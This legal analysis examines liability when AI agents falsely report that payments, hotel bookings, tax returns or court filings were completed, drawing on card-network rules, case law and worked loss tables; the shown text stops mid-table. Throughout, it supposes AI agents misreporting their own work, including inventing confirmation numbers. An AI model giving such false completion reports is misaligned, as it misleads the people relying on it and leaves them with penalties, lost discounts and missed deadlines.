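Visa's rule on "any actions" is better read as helping to decide who bears a disputed card payment. Read alone, the phrase might include a false report, since the provider sends the message. But the AI company TinyFish quotes Visa's rules as making the cardholder responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". That wording fits a charge the agent made, but makes little sense for a message about a charge that doesn't exist. The rule therefore shouldn't give the provider a defence when its own customer complains about a false report, although the provider might put a similar rule in its terms of use.

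The confirmation rule is more helpful. If an agent reports a card payment and the agent's provider can't produce a confirmation a week later, the user has good evidence that the payment never went through. The 120 days run from the processing date, so the rule doesn't require a platform to keep records of unprocessed attempts.

FBT Gibbons observed that Mastercard's public Transaction Processing Rules did not mention agents when Visa's already did, so disputes fell under general rules on authentication and stored cards. Under Mastercard's guidance, agent payments should have clear user intent, secure credentials and a verifiable agent, but Chargeflow notes that the guidance doesn't state who is liable. TinyFish found no dispute code specific to agents in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides.

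A chargeback can only reverse a card payment that was made. It may help if the supplier's processor charged the manufacturer's card but the supplier never received or credited the money. It can't recover the discount the manufacturer lost because its agent never reached the checkout. Payments in stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value, may offer even less protection. FBT Gibbons notes that x402 gives users no right to a chargeback, so a payment to the wrong address may be impossible to recover.

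### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Chargeflow reports that it is available to US ChatGPT Pro subscribers aged 18 or over with an eligible US card. The wallet uses tokens instead of card numbers, and the user approves each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID. OpenAI plans to add spending limits and pre-approved purchases but has given no date.

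Approval makes it hard for a user to claim later that a payment was unauthorised. Like an AP2 mandate, approval can help show that the user tried to pay on time, but it doesn't prove that the payment succeeded. A user who has just approved a payment with Face ID may find a false "payment complete" message especially convincing.

### Who the banks and their critics think should pay

The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for US retail banks, accepts that existing protections may not cover agents. If a consumer gives payment credentials to an agent that makes an unintended purchase, the consumer may be liable rather than the bank. The association still expects customers to ask their banks for help and compensation. It thinks new legislation is unlikely and may be unnecessary, and suggests private network rules that would bind developers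 and merchants as well as banks.

Private rules could deal with false completion reports quite easily. They could forbid an agent from calling a payment complete until the bank or processor confirmed it, and make the agent's developer pay the late fee if the agent did so anyway. But the consumer might not be able to enforce these rules. The white paper also warns that agents may move payments to newer systems with fewer protections than the card networks offer.

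PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports a New York enforcement attorney's view that AI companies should bear losses when their software goes beyond its instructions. The case for this is at least as strong when the software does less than its user asked and conceals it, since the company is better placed than the bank or the user to prevent the false report. According to Chargeflow, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, has asked the US consumer finance regulator to update Regulation E so that consumers who use approved agents keep their right to have errors corrected. That would help the designer only if the new rule counted as an error a transfer that the agent reported but never made.

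Reform is further along in Europe, but neither the EU nor the UK has new rules in force. An HM Treasury consultation published on 14 July 2026 asked whether UK rules on consent, checks and liability need to change for agent payments. Chargeflow reports that it closed on 6 October and that the Treasury had not responded by 16 November. EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation and a third Payment Services Directive in November 2025, but these do not apply yet, so PSD2 still governs.

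### The $12,000 invoice, item by item

Suppose the manufacturer's invoice is for $12,000. The supplier gives a $240 discount for payment by Friday and charges $180 if payment is late. On Wednesday the manufacturer tells its agent to pay, and the agent reports success the same day. When no money arrives, the supplier stops shipping, as the contract allows, which costs the manufacturer $5,000 in profit. The manufacturer has a US business account on ordinary terms. The table shows who bears each loss before any claim against the agent's provider.

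| Item | The agent sent nothing | The bank did not execute the order | The agent used a closed account, and the money came back | The bank sent the money to the wrong account by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$12,000 price** | No loss, because the manufacturer still has the money | No loss once the bank refunds anything it took | No loss once the refund arrives | The bank |
| **$240 discount** | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
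| **$180 late charge** | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, with an arguable claim if the bank had agreed to execute | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, with an arguable claim against the bank |
| **$5,000 profit** | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, unless the bank agreed in writing to cover it | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, unless the bank agreed in writing to cover it |

Whether the late charge can be recovered is arguable, because Article 4A allows "incidental expenses" and it is unclear whether these include a fee owed to a supplier. A bank would call the charge a consequential loss. If the agent had typed a stranger's account number, the manufacturer might also have to bear the loss of the $12,000, at least until it recovered the money from the stranger.

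If the agent sent nothing, the manufacturer loses $5,420 and has no claim against its bank. An accurate report on Wednesday would have left two days to pay another way, so the whole sum is reliance loss, which the manufacturer could try to recover from the provider. If the agent had first tried to pay after the bank's Friday cut-off, the manufacturer would have missed the discount and incurred the late charge even with an accurate report. Its reliance loss would then be at most the remaining $5,000, and only if a prompt payment on Monday would have kept the supplier shipping.

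The result also changes if the contract did not allow the supplier to stop. The supplier would then be in breach itself, and the manufacturer should claim the $5,000 from the supplier before turning to the provider.

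## Bookings that do not exist

A hotel's agent may form a contract just by telling a traveller "your room is booked". If it does, the traveller can claim for breach without proving that the hotel lied or was careless. Payments are different, because an agent can't pay an invoice by saying that it has paid.

In *Wells v. Holiday Inns, Inc* (1981), a federal district court in Missouri considered claims by Vernon Wells and Robert Hughes, who had reserved rooms in San Francisco for a trade convention. Their confirmation slips held the rooms until 6 p.m., but the hotel turned them away when they arrived at about 3 p.m. The court rejected their fraud claim because the hotel had meant to provide the rooms when it sent the slips, but upheld their contract claim because they had arrived on time and the hotel had not kept its promise.

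Similarly, if a shop's agent confirms an order for goods that never reached the warehouse, UCC § 2-712 lets the buyer promptly buy the goods elsewhere and claim the extra cost from the shop.

### When a confirmation makes the contract

The traveller first has to show that the message counts as the hotel's, which is usually easy if the hotel put the agent on its own website. It may be harder to tell which company counts as the hotel, because a chain can run the chat agent while a franchisee runs the building. Lathrop GPM's *North Carolina Federal Court Rejects Hotel Franchisor's Motion to Dismiss* describes a 2024 case in which a guest had prepaid through the Extended Stay America chain's online system. The court let her contract claim against the chain proceed, partly because she alleged that the chain controlled how hotel staff treated guests.

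The messages must also settle the essentials, such as the dates, the kind of room and the price. A web page advertising rooms from $180 is normally only an invitation to make offers, as the Singapore High Court (2004) explained in *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, a case about online sales. The traveller's request for particular nights is then the offer, and the agent's reply is the acceptance. But if the traveller only asks whether the hotel has space during the trade fair and the agent answers "You're all set!", the exchange may not be definite enough to enforce.

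A term in the hotel's conditions can also delay the contract. Morgan Lewis notes that terms for AI booking services may make a reservation final only once the company issues a separate confirmation. If the traveller agreed to such a term, "your room is booked" may be only a progress update. The hotel's argument is weaker if it put the term where the traveller was unlikely to see it, and weaker still if the agent made up a confirmation number, because the traveller then received what they had agreed to wait for.

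### The hotel's other defences

A hotel might argue that the confirmation was an obvious mistake. In the Singapore case, a seller listed laser printers that normally cost S$3,854 at S$66, and its system automatically confirmed the orders. The High Court treated the automated messages as the seller's own and warned online merchants to check that such messages reflect their intentions. The buyers still lost, because customers can't enforce a contract if they knew, or should have known, that the offer they accepted was a mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2005) upheld that result, although the seller had failed on every other defence.

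If a hotel confirms an ordinary room at $180 when it has none free, the guest cannot see the mistake. It would be different if the front desk had told the guest that the hotel was full and the guest then persuaded the chat agent to confirm a room anyway.

Being full is unlikely to excuse the hotel either. In *Wells*, the Missouri court rejected a defence of impossibility, partly because the hotel apparently had rooms it was holding for guests with guaranteed or prepaid reservations. A hotel whose agent confirms rooms without checking the reservation system seems to have even less excuse. The North Carolina court also refused to let the chain rely on its terms to cancel a prepaid reservation on its own initiative.

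### When the traveller's own assistant says it

A hotel is not bound when a traveller's own assistant says a room is booked, even if the assistant invents a confirmation number. The hotel is bound only if its own agent or staff confirmed the room to the assistant, so the traveller should get the assistant's log before giving up on the hotel.

Otherwise the traveller has to seek compensation from the assistant's provider. The closest precedents involve human travel agencies. In *Bucholtz v. Sirotkin Travel Ltd* (1973), a small claims case in Nassau County, New York, an agency told a customer that she and her husband would stay at the Aladdin Hotel in Las Vegas, but the hotel had no reservation and the couple ended up in a motel half a mile out of town. The agency had never checked the booking. Judge Francis Donovan held that it had a duty to "verify or confirm the reservations" and could not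 pass the blame to a wholesaler the customer hadn't agreed to. He awarded $106, a third of the price of the trip.

Donovan reasoned that customers choose a travel agency for its special skill and are entitled to rely on it. This reasoning fits an AI assistant sold for booking travel fairly well, but it fits a general-purpose assistant less well. In a later New York case, *Shlivko v. Good Luck Travel, Inc* (2003), Judge Jack Battaglia accepted that agencies must confirm reservations, but he warned against holding them strictly liable for the quality of a hotel when they earn about 15% of the price. The provider of an AI assistant may earn much less than that on a booking, although checking whether a reservation exists costs far less than inspecting the hotel.

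### Booking sites in between

An online travel agency can act for the hotel, for the traveller or for itself. *Spiro v. Pence* (1991) notes that New York courts have disagreed about whom travel agents act for, and *Rottman v El Al Israel Airlines* cites an earlier decision that one agent can act for both sides. The court in *Barton v. Wonderful World of Travel* held that an agent paid by commission from the hotel could still be the customer's agent.

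Fortune's *The dirty little secret of online travel sites* (2011) describes how such a booking can fail without any AI. Expedia sold the writer a room at a Hampton Inn that had stopped taking reservations that morning. An Expedia executive said that either its inventory system or the hotel's must have been overwhelmed. Who would owe the guest a room in such a case depends on the site's role:

- **The site acts for the hotel.** If it has authority to sell the hotel's rooms, its confirmation is the hotel's acceptance. A hotel that has privately told the site to stop selling may still be bound if its own conduct leads guests to believe that the site can confirm rooms.
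- **The site acts for the traveller.** The hotel owes nothing if the request never reached it. The traveller has to claim against the site for failing to take reasonable care, as in *Bucholtz*.
- **The site sells the room itself.** The site has promised a room and breaks its own contract by not providing one.

In *Lumauig v. Philippine Airlines* (1985), the airline had sold a passenger a $350 trip to Hong Kong with three hotel nights and admitted that nobody had reserved the hotel. At the airline's request, the court dismissed the passenger's $50,000 claim for mental distress. The airline did not seek dismissal of a separate $3,000 claim for out-of-pocket expenses.

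The best places to start when working out the site's role are its terms, the confirmation page and the company name on the card statement. None is conclusive. For example, the card statement may name the site because it collected the money for the hotel.

### Special rules for travel sellers

EU law makes some of these questions unnecessary for package holidays. Article 21 of the Package Travel Directive makes a trader liable for errors caused by technical defects in its booking system. A trader that has agreed to arrange a package is also liable for errors made during the booking process. In both cases, the trader is not liable for errors attributable to the traveller or caused by unavoidable and extraordinary circumstances.

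Prager, in *Collective Commentary about the New Package Travel Directive*, reads the article as making the trader the traveller dealt with liable, though that trader can then try to recover the loss from whoever caused the error. The loss can include the price of rooms at another hotel. The traveller must prove the error, and Prager expects that the trader must prove any exception. But she thinks countries may differ on whether an agency is liable when it passed on a request that the hotel then failed to record.

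No court seems to have decided whether a language model's false statement that a booking was made is a technical defect. Such a statement fits more easily under errors made during the booking process, but that part of the article covers only packages and, for now, linked travel arrangements, which are looser combinations of separately purchased services. A trader might also argue that an error by the traveller's own assistant is attributable to the traveller.

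The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/1024* (2026) revises these rules: it removes linked travel arrangements from Article 21 but leaves the two exceptions in place. It took effect on 28 May 2026, but EU countries do not have to apply the new rules until 29 March 2029. A package will still need at least two types of travel service for the same trip, so a hotel room on its own will not qualify.

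A booking agent could create a package by accident under the new rules. Suppose a traveller hasn't yet booked a room, and a site's agent invites them to add a flight without warning that the two won't form a package. If the traveller books both on the site within 24 hours, the site becomes the organiser. It can't escape an organiser's duties by calling itself an intermediary. Someone travelling to a trade fair can also benefit from these rules, unless their trip falls under a general business travel agreement.

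US Department of Transportation rules almost describe a false completion report, but only for flights. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Policies relating to unfair and deceptive practices*, the department treats it as unfair or deceptive for a ticket agent to represent that it has arranged a reservation "without a binding commitment with an air carrier". It generally takes the same view of an airline or ticket agent that calls a seat confirmed before the passenger has a ticket showing it. The department doesn't have to prove intent. These rules guide the department's enforcement, so a stranded passenger can complain to it but still needs a contract or another legal ground to claim the cost of a replacement.

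Some states, including California and Florida, require sellers of travel to register. These laws mainly protect money that customers have already paid. They may help a traveller recover a charge for a booking that doesn't exist, but are less likely to cover a more expensive replacement.

### The hotel case in figures

Suppose the traveller asked for three nights at $180 a night, or $540 in all. The hotel has no reservation and no free room, and the cheapest comparable room in town costs $420 a night, or $1,260 for the three nights. The extra cost is $720.

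| Who said "your room is booked" | Does the hotel owe a room? | Who bears the $720 |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel's agent | Yes, if the message accepted the traveller's offer | The hotel |
| The traveller's own assistant, which invented the booking | No | The traveller, unless the provider is liable |
| A booking site acting for the hotel | Yes, if it had actual or apparent authority | The hotel |
| A booking site acting for the traveller | No, if the request never reached the hotel | The site if it was careless, otherwise the traveller |
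| A booking site selling the room itself | Usually not, because the site made the promise | The site |

A traveller who had prepaid the $540 could also claim that back. The replacement must be comparable, so someone who takes a $420 suite when a similar room is available for $300 can claim only $360.

The contract claim can also be worth more than a claim based on reliance. The hotel owes $720 because it promised a room at $180, regardless of what other hotels were charging on the day of the confirmation. A claim against the assistant's provider for the false report depends on how much an accurate report would have saved the traveller. If the cheapest comparable room already cost $300 when the assistant made its report, the traveller would have paid $360 extra anyway, so the false report added only the other $360.

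Lost business is much harder to recover. Wells and Hughes claimed they had missed the chance to buy equipment at the convention, but the court held that the hotel could not reasonably have contemplated such losses when it took the reservations. They also failed to prove that they had lost any particular deal because they did not get the rooms. The hotel had found them rooms elsewhere, and they spent less on lodging overall than they had planned. Wells recovered $38 for taxis and parking, and Hughes recovered $4 for a taxi.

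Courts disagree about compensation for a spoiled trip. The judge in *Wells* wrote that he was tempted to award up to $500 for distress but did not think state law allowed it. He discussed a 1972 Hawaii case in which two families received $600 and $400 after a hotel overbooked. Clicklaw's *Travel Services*, a guide to British Columbia law, lists extra hotel costs among the expenses a liable travel agent must normally pay.

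### A day's warning from a missing email

A claimant can't recover a loss that reasonable steps would have avoided. Lawyers call this the duty to mitigate, although nobody can sue the traveller for failing to mitigate. The failure only reduces the damages, and the defendant normally has to prove what the traveller should have done and how much it would have saved.

Suppose the hotel's agent wrote that the room was booked and that a confirmation email would follow. No email has arrived by the day before the trip, but the traveller does not call the hotel. A call would have revealed the problem while comparable rooms still cost $260. If a court decides that the traveller should have called, the hotel owes $240, the extra cost of three nights at $260, and the traveller bears the other $480. If every comparable room already cost $420 by then, calling would not have reduced the loss, and the hotel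 owes the full $720.

The traveller has a good argument that the missing email wasn't enough of a warning. Emails go astray, and the hotel is badly placed to complain that a guest believed the hotel's own agent. The hotel's case is stronger if its agent told the traveller to call if nothing arrived. If the traveller had agreed that no booking was final until the email came, there may be no contract to breach, and the traveller would have to sue over the false statement instead.

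The same missing email can reduce a claim against a booking site or the provider of the traveller's assistant. In a negligence claim, many US courts would also consider comparative fault, which divides the loss according to each side's share of the blame. A traveller found 20% at fault for a $720 loss would recover $576.

The rule still applies once the traveller is at the front desk. Under Holiday Inn's manual, staff had to find a displaced guest another room and pay any difference in price and the taxi fare. If a hotel makes that offer and the room is comparable, a traveller who refuses it and pays $420 elsewhere will probably bear the extra cost. If the hotel offers nothing, the traveller should call several other hotels and write down their prices. The customer in *Barton* spent $35 on long-distance calls before accepting that nothing else was available.

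## Filings that were never lodged

If an agent falsely reports that it has filed a tax return, the tax authority charges the taxpayer for filing late. US courts have dealt with the closest human equivalent, an accountant or lawyer who wrongly assures a client that a return has been filed. The client has usually had to pay the penalty and then try to recover it from the preparer.

### What the IRS sends, and to whom

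An electronic return often passes through more than one firm. The "originator", often the accountant, starts the submission, and a "transmitter" sends it to the IRS, the US tax authority. The IRS replies to the transmitter, not the taxpayer. According to IRS guidance, its first message comes immediately and confirms only that the transmission arrived. Within 24 hours the IRS also creates an acknowledgement that accepts or rejects the return. An agent that mistakes the first message for an acceptance will report the filing too early.

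Publication 1345, the IRS's rules for firms that e-file individual returns, states that a return "isn't considered filed until the IRS acknowledges acceptance". The transmitter must collect the acknowledgement within two working days and pass it on within another two. If the IRS rejects the return and the originator can't fix the problem, the originator must take reasonable steps to tell the taxpayer within 24 hours. A taxpayer can ask the originator for the return's submission number and the date the IRS accepted it.

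A rejected return can still be on time. If the taxpayer submitted it by the due date, they can correct and resubmit it electronically up to five calendar days after that date. They can also file on paper by the due date or within ten days of the rejection notice, whichever is later. Thomson Reuters' *Grace periods for retransmission of rejected e-filed returns and extensions* lists ten days for rejected business returns. The University of Illinois Tax School's *How to Correct Rejected E-filed Tax Returns* lists five days for rejected requests for more time to file.

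None of these periods helps if the agent submitted nothing by the due date. But if the agent submitted the return by then and reported its rejection as a success, only the false report kept the taxpayer from correcting the return in time.

### A duty the taxpayer can't hand over

Robert Boyle, the executor of his mother's estate, hired a lawyer to prepare the estate's tax return. He called several times and was told the lawyer would file "in plenty of time." The lawyer had left the deadline off his calendar and filed three months late, and the IRS charged the estate a penalty of $17,124.45.

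Section 6651 of the Internal Revenue Code excuses a late return if the taxpayer had "reasonable cause" and did not wilfully neglect the deadline. The taxpayer must have used ordinary care and still been unable to file on time. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), the Supreme Court unanimously held that relying on an agent to file is not reasonable cause. A client can rely on an expert's advice about the law, such as whether they need to file at all, because most clients can't tell whether such advice is wrong. But anyone can find out a deadline and make sure they meet it. Under the ruling, causes beyond the taxpayer's control, such as illness or postal delays, may still excuse a late return.

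The Court added that Boyle's trust in his lawyer might have been reasonable "as between them". So a client who has no excuse to offer the IRS may still have a good claim against the preparer.

### When the preparer says the return is filed

*Christopher Haynes, et al v. USA* (2019), a Fifth Circuit decision, is closer to a false completion report than Boyle's case, in which the lawyer promised to file but never claimed to have done so. On the last day allowed, the Hayneses' accountant, John Dunbar, sent their return to a software company for filing and told Mr Haynes that he had filed it on time. The company passed it to the IRS, which rejected it because a Social Security number was on the wrong line. For unknown reasons, no rejection notice reached Dunbar or his clients, who learned of the problem ten months later.

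The trial court ruled for the government under *Boyle*. The Fifth Circuit set that judgment aside without deciding whether *Boyle* applies to electronic filing. It reasoned that clients who are held responsible for an agent's carelessness should also benefit from an agent's diligence. A jury might find that Dunbar had reasonably taken the IRS's silence for acceptance, which would give the Hayneses reasonable cause too unless they had been careless themselves. The court sent the case back to resolve that question. Tax Controversy 360's *Reasonable Cause for E-Filing Errors* notes that the decision left many people who file electronically unsure of their position. The opinion is not binding precedent.

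The Eleventh Circuit decided the question in *Lee v. United States* (2023), which appears in full in Tax Notes' *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Boyle Rule Applies to E-Filed Returns*. Wayne Lee, a Florida surgeon, hired an accountant to file his returns for 2014 to 2016. Each year he reviewed the return and signed Form 8879, which authorised the accountant to file it electronically. The accountant filed none of the three returns. Lee found out in December 2018, after an IRS agent visited his office.

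The IRS charged Lee more than $70,000 in late-filing and late-payment penalties. He also lost the $288,409 he had overpaid on his 2014 tax. He had asked the IRS to put that money towards the next year's bill, but by the time he filed, the period for claiming the credit had run out.

Lee made three arguments, and the court rejected them all:

- **Signing the form left him nothing more to do.** The court replied that Form 8879 gives permission to file and does not itself file anything. A signed payment mandate has the same weakness as proof that a payment was made.
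- **The accountant had the legal duty to transmit the return.** The court held that this did not replace Lee's own duty. He could have prepared the returns himself, or filed the accountant's versions on paper.
- **Electronic filing was too complex for him to control.** About 90% of individual taxpayers filed electronically in 2021, so the court thought this excuse would cover nearly everyone.

The court added that Lee would have lost even without *Boyle*, because he never confirmed the filing with his accountant or the IRS. A taxpayer who asked and got a false answer could try to distinguish the case on that ground. Judge Barbara Lagoa, who agreed with the result, wrote that it was unclear whether Lee would have escaped the penalties if his accountant had lied about filing.

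Procedurally Taxing's *Boyle Strikes Again* describes *Lindsay v. United States*, in which a lawyer assured an imprisoned client that he was filing the client's returns, but filed none and embezzled the client's money. The client still owed the penalties. A taxpayer probably has a better chance of avoiding them on facts like those in *Haynes*, where the preparer did submit a return on time.

### Can a client watch an electronic filing?

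The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, thinks *Boyle* is unfair to people who file electronically. *Extend Reasonable Cause Defense for the Failure-to-File Penalty* (2022) points out that a rejection goes through the software company to the preparer, so the client has no practical way to check. After *Lee*, the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024) again proposed legislation to let taxpayers who rely on a preparer to e-file claim reasonable cause.

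Lagoa shared some of this concern but noted that taxpayers can check with the IRS by phone or on its website. They can also file on paper, though she accepted that this defeats the purpose of electronic filing.

The Advocate's objection is strongest in the first few days, when a rejected return can still be fixed and the client may have no reason to worry. It weakens as signs of a problem appear. The Hayneses' return showed more than $40,000 still to pay, and they made no payment for ten months. The government argued that this should have prompted them to ask what had happened to the return.

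### Does the rule cover software?

*Boyle* probably still applies when a taxpayer relies on an AI agent, even though the AI isn't a legal agent. The Court reasoned that meeting a deadline takes no special training, which is just as true when the taxpayer uses software. Treating the AI agent as a mere tool may even hurt the taxpayer. A program can't be diligent, so the taxpayer couldn't point to its diligence as the Hayneses could point to their accountant's.

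The closest software case is *Spottiswood v. United States*, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided in 2018. John Spottiswood entered a dependent's Social Security number incorrectly in TurboTax, a tax program. The IRS rejected the return the same day, and TurboTax emailed him to say so. He didn't read the email or check in the program whether the return had been accepted until many months later, and he didn't notice that $395,619 in tax had never left his bank account. The court upheld a late-filing penalty of $89,014.27.

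In a 2018 commentary on the ruling, Tax Notes sympathised with Spottiswood's argument that the IRS would have accepted a paper return with the same error. The court found that he had not proved this.

TurboTax's messages to Spottiswood were accurate. A designer whose agent wrongly reported "the IRS has accepted your return" would have a better case, because reading the agent's messages would not have revealed the problem. The IRS could still argue that the designer should have looked for the IRS's own acknowledgement. In *Lee*, the Eleventh Circuit also cited the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *All Stacked Up Masonry, Inc. v. USA* for the proposition that relying on tax software is not reasonable cause.

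Courts have been more open to taxpayers who received bad legal advice from software. In *Huang v. United States of America* (2025), a woman had not reported gifts from her parents abroad because TurboTax told her she didn't need to. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let her claim proceed, noting that the Tax Court had accepted in 2011 that good-faith reliance on software can support a defence. Thomson Reuters' *Foreign gift penalty suit partially survives IRS attempt to dismiss* reports a similar ruling from May 2026. Neither ruling decided whether the taxpayer had reasonable cause.

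This follows *Boyle*'s distinction between advice and deadlines, but it could produce odd results for AI agents, which often both advise on returns and file them. The designer may have an excuse if an agent wrongly says that no return is due, but probably not if the same agent wrongly says that it has filed the return.

Under the IRS's manual, software failures can be beyond a filer's control, at least for information returns, which report payments and other transactions. Journal of Accountancy's *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information reporting failures* describes a Tax Court case in which a car business tried this defence and lost. The defence seems to fit a program that crashes on the due date better than one that sends a false message, since the taxpayer can check whether the message is true.

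### The tax case in figures

Suppose the self-employed designer owed $20,000, which was supposed to leave their bank account when the IRS accepted the return. The agent reported that it had filed the return, but it had sent nothing. The designer filed and paid four months late.

The late-filing penalty is 5% of the unpaid tax for each month or part of a month, up to 25%. The late-payment penalty is normally 0.5% a month, also up to 25%. When both apply in the same month, § 6651(c) reduces the late-filing penalty by the late-payment penalty, so the combined rate is 5%:

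$20,000 × (4.5% + 0.5%) × 4 months = $4,000, before interest.

Spottiswood's penalties follow the same formula. He reached the five-month limit for late filing, so the IRS charged him 4.5% for each of the five months, or 22.5% of $395,619.

| What happened | Late-filing penalty | Late-payment penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed and paid four months late | $3,600 | $400 | $4,000 |
| Filed and paid one day late | $900 | $100 | $1,000 |
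| Filed on time, paid four months late | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| Filed four months late, paid on time | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last row has no late-filing penalty because the IRS calculates it on the net amount due (The Tax Adviser, 2015). A taxpayer can therefore limit the damage by paying the tax separately and checking that the money has left the account. But Lee had overpaid his tax and still lost his 2014 credit because he filed too late to claim it.

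The portion of the $4,000 that is reliance loss depends on when the agent failed. If it failed at noon on the due date, an accurate report would have left time to file, so the false report cost the designer the full $4,000. If it failed two minutes before midnight, the designer would probably have filed a day late and owed $1,000 anyway, so the false report added only $3,000.

A designer with a good record may owe no penalty. In July 2026 the IRS announced in *Automatic Exemption from Penalty* (2026) that it would stop charging certain late-filing and late-payment penalties to eligible taxpayers who had complied on time for the previous three years. The exemption replaces an older form of relief that taxpayers had to request and that will no longer be available for original returns due from 1 January 2027. The designer would still owe interest, and the late return would presumably count against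 them if they missed another deadline in the next three years.

Taxpayers who don't qualify should still ask the IRS for relief before suing, though it may refuse. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS late filing penalties* describes a couple whose preparer forgot to press "send" on a request for more time. The federal district court for the Middle District of Tennessee recorded their penalty as $120,607.27, and they got no relief. Another couple, whose preparer also failed to file an extension request, paid the balance of their penalties in June 2019, claimed a refund the next month and sued for it in federal district court in Maryland in May 2021.

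### Reasonable excuse in the UK

UK law gives more weight to what the taxpayer did to check. Schedule 55 to the Finance Act 2009 penalises many late returns but excuses a taxpayer with a "reasonable excuse". Relying on another person counts only if the taxpayer took reasonable care to avoid the failure. A designer who asked an accountant for the tax authority's receipt, and got a convincing forgery, might therefore escape a penalty that a US court would probably uphold under *Boyle*.

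The restriction on relying on "any other person" may not apply to an AI agent, since a program isn't a person. A tribunal would then ask, following *Perrin v HMRC* (2018), whether the facts, including what the taxpayer believed, amount to an objectively reasonable excuse. Believing an agent for a day or two might be reasonable, but ignoring a reminder from the tax authority would be hard to defend. The taxpayer must also file without unreasonable delay once the excuse ends.

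### Court deadlines

An AI agent can also wrongly tell a lawyer that it has filed a document. US federal courts' electronic filing systems issue a notice for each filing. If there is no notice and the document isn't on the docket, the lawyer shouldn't believe the agent. Whether the court can excuse the mistake depends on which deadline was missed.

| Filing missed in a federal civil case | Can the court accept it late? |
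|---|---|
| Most filings, such as a response to a motion | Yes, for "excusable neglect" |
| A motion for a new trial or to alter a judgment | No, the rules forbid an extension |
| A notice of appeal | Usually only if the party asks within 30 days after the deadline and shows good cause or excusable neglect |

In *Pioneer Investment Services v. Brunswick Associates* (1993), the Supreme Court said that courts judging excusable neglect should consider the harm to the other side, the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the party could have controlled the cause, and whether the party acted in good faith. A lawyer who believed an agent's report that a filing went through can probably show good faith, but will have trouble explaining why nobody checked the docket.

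Appeal deadlines set by statute are much stricter. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a judge mistakenly gave a prisoner 17 days to appeal when the law allowed 14. He filed within the 17 days but after the 14-day limit, and the Supreme Court held that the courts had no power to hear his appeal. An AI agent's false report that an appeal had been filed would almost certainly not excuse a missed deadline either, since even a judge's mistake didn't.

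Federal rules extend many deadlines when the clerk's office is inaccessible, which can include a failure of the court's filing system. A failure of the lawyer's software is much less likely to qualify. The extra time normally ends soon after the court's system returns, so a lawyer who believes an AI agent's false report that a document was filed during the outage may miss the extended deadline too.

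### What the preparer or software company may owe

A client can sue a human preparer for breach of contract or professional negligence. Lee sued his accountant and the accountant's firm, and they settled in early 2020. The Eleventh Circuit wrote that the accountant might have to reimburse Lee even though Lee remained liable to the IRS.

The client can normally claim the penalties and the cost of correcting the problem, but not the tax they owed anyway. US courts disagree about whether the client can also claim interest, partly because the client had the use of the money in the meantime. A lost refund or credit can be worth far more than the penalties, as it was for Lee.

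The designer has a less certain claim against a software company. Consumer tax programs often come with an accuracy guarantee, but it typically covers only penalties and interest caused by a calculation error. If the agent calculated the tax correctly but never filed the return, the guarantee probably doesn't apply. The designer would have to rely on a promise that covers filing or bring a claim over the false report, and the company's terms may cap its liability.

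The designer should also find out whether the agent's provider acted as the originator or only operated another company's tax program. An originator that received a rejection and reported success has broken the IRS rule requiring it to tell the taxpayer about the rejection, and the IRS can penalise it for that. The rule doesn't itself entitle the designer to compensation, but it is good evidence of the care a competent filing service should take.

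## Suing over the statement: fraud, negligent misrepresentation and reliance

Someone who believed a false completion report may have a claim for misrepresentation even if nobody promised that the payment, booking or filing would succeed. How far the law protects them depends largely on what the speaker knew.

Suppose an airline's chat agent writes "your refund has been processed" to a customer who is owed $600, but the airline's records show no refund. The message is about the past, so it was true or false when the agent sent it. "You will have your refund by Friday" is instead a promise, which is normally a misrepresentation only if the speaker did not intend to keep it.

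The airline owed the customer the $600 before the agent wrote anything, so the statement did not cause that loss, and the customer can still claim the money as a debt. A misrepresentation claim covers only losses from relying on the statement, such as a $35 overdraft fee for spending money that never arrived, or a missed deadline for disputing the charge with the card issuer.

### Fraudulent, negligent and innocent statements

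Most US courts start with the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under § 525, a speaker is liable for fraud if they make a fraudulent misrepresentation to induce someone to act, or to refrain from acting, and that person justifiably relies on it and loses money. Section 526 treats a statement as fraudulent if the speaker:

- knows or believes that it is false,
- lacks the confidence in it that they state or imply, or
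- knows that they lack the basis for it that they state or imply.

The last of these matters most here, because "your refund has been processed" implies that the airline's system has confirmed the refund.

Under Section 552, a business that supplies false information to guide others "in their business transactions" is liable for negligence if it did not take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating the information. That wording fits the manufacturer's claim better than a claim by a family on holiday. The section also protects only the people the business meant to inform, or knew the recipient would inform, and only in the kind of transaction it had in mind.

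Under § 552C, even an innocent speaker can be liable, but only for a statement that induced a sale, rental or exchange with the claimant. Damages are limited to the difference in value between what the claimant gave and what they received. A refund message usually comes after the sale, so this section rarely helps the customer. If the customer buys another ticket because they think the refund has arrived, they still get a ticket worth what they paid, so there is no difference to recover.

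English law makes similar distinctions. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that fraud requires a false statement made knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, not caring whether it is true. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), it recognised a duty of care where a speaker assumes responsibility for a statement and someone reasonably relies on it.

In English law, section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 is easier for a claimant to use, because the speaker must prove that they believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to do so. But it applies only if the statement led the claimant into a contract with the speaker. Suppose the manufacturer's assistant tells the supplier "we have paid your last invoice", and the supplier therefore signs a new contract. The manufacturer would have to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the invoice was paid,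 and an unchecked message from its own assistant might not be enough.

| Type of claim | What the airline must have known or done | Would it cover "your refund has been processed"? |
|---|---|---|
| **Fraud** | Knew that the message was false or that it had no basis for it, or did not care | Only with evidence of what people at the airline knew |
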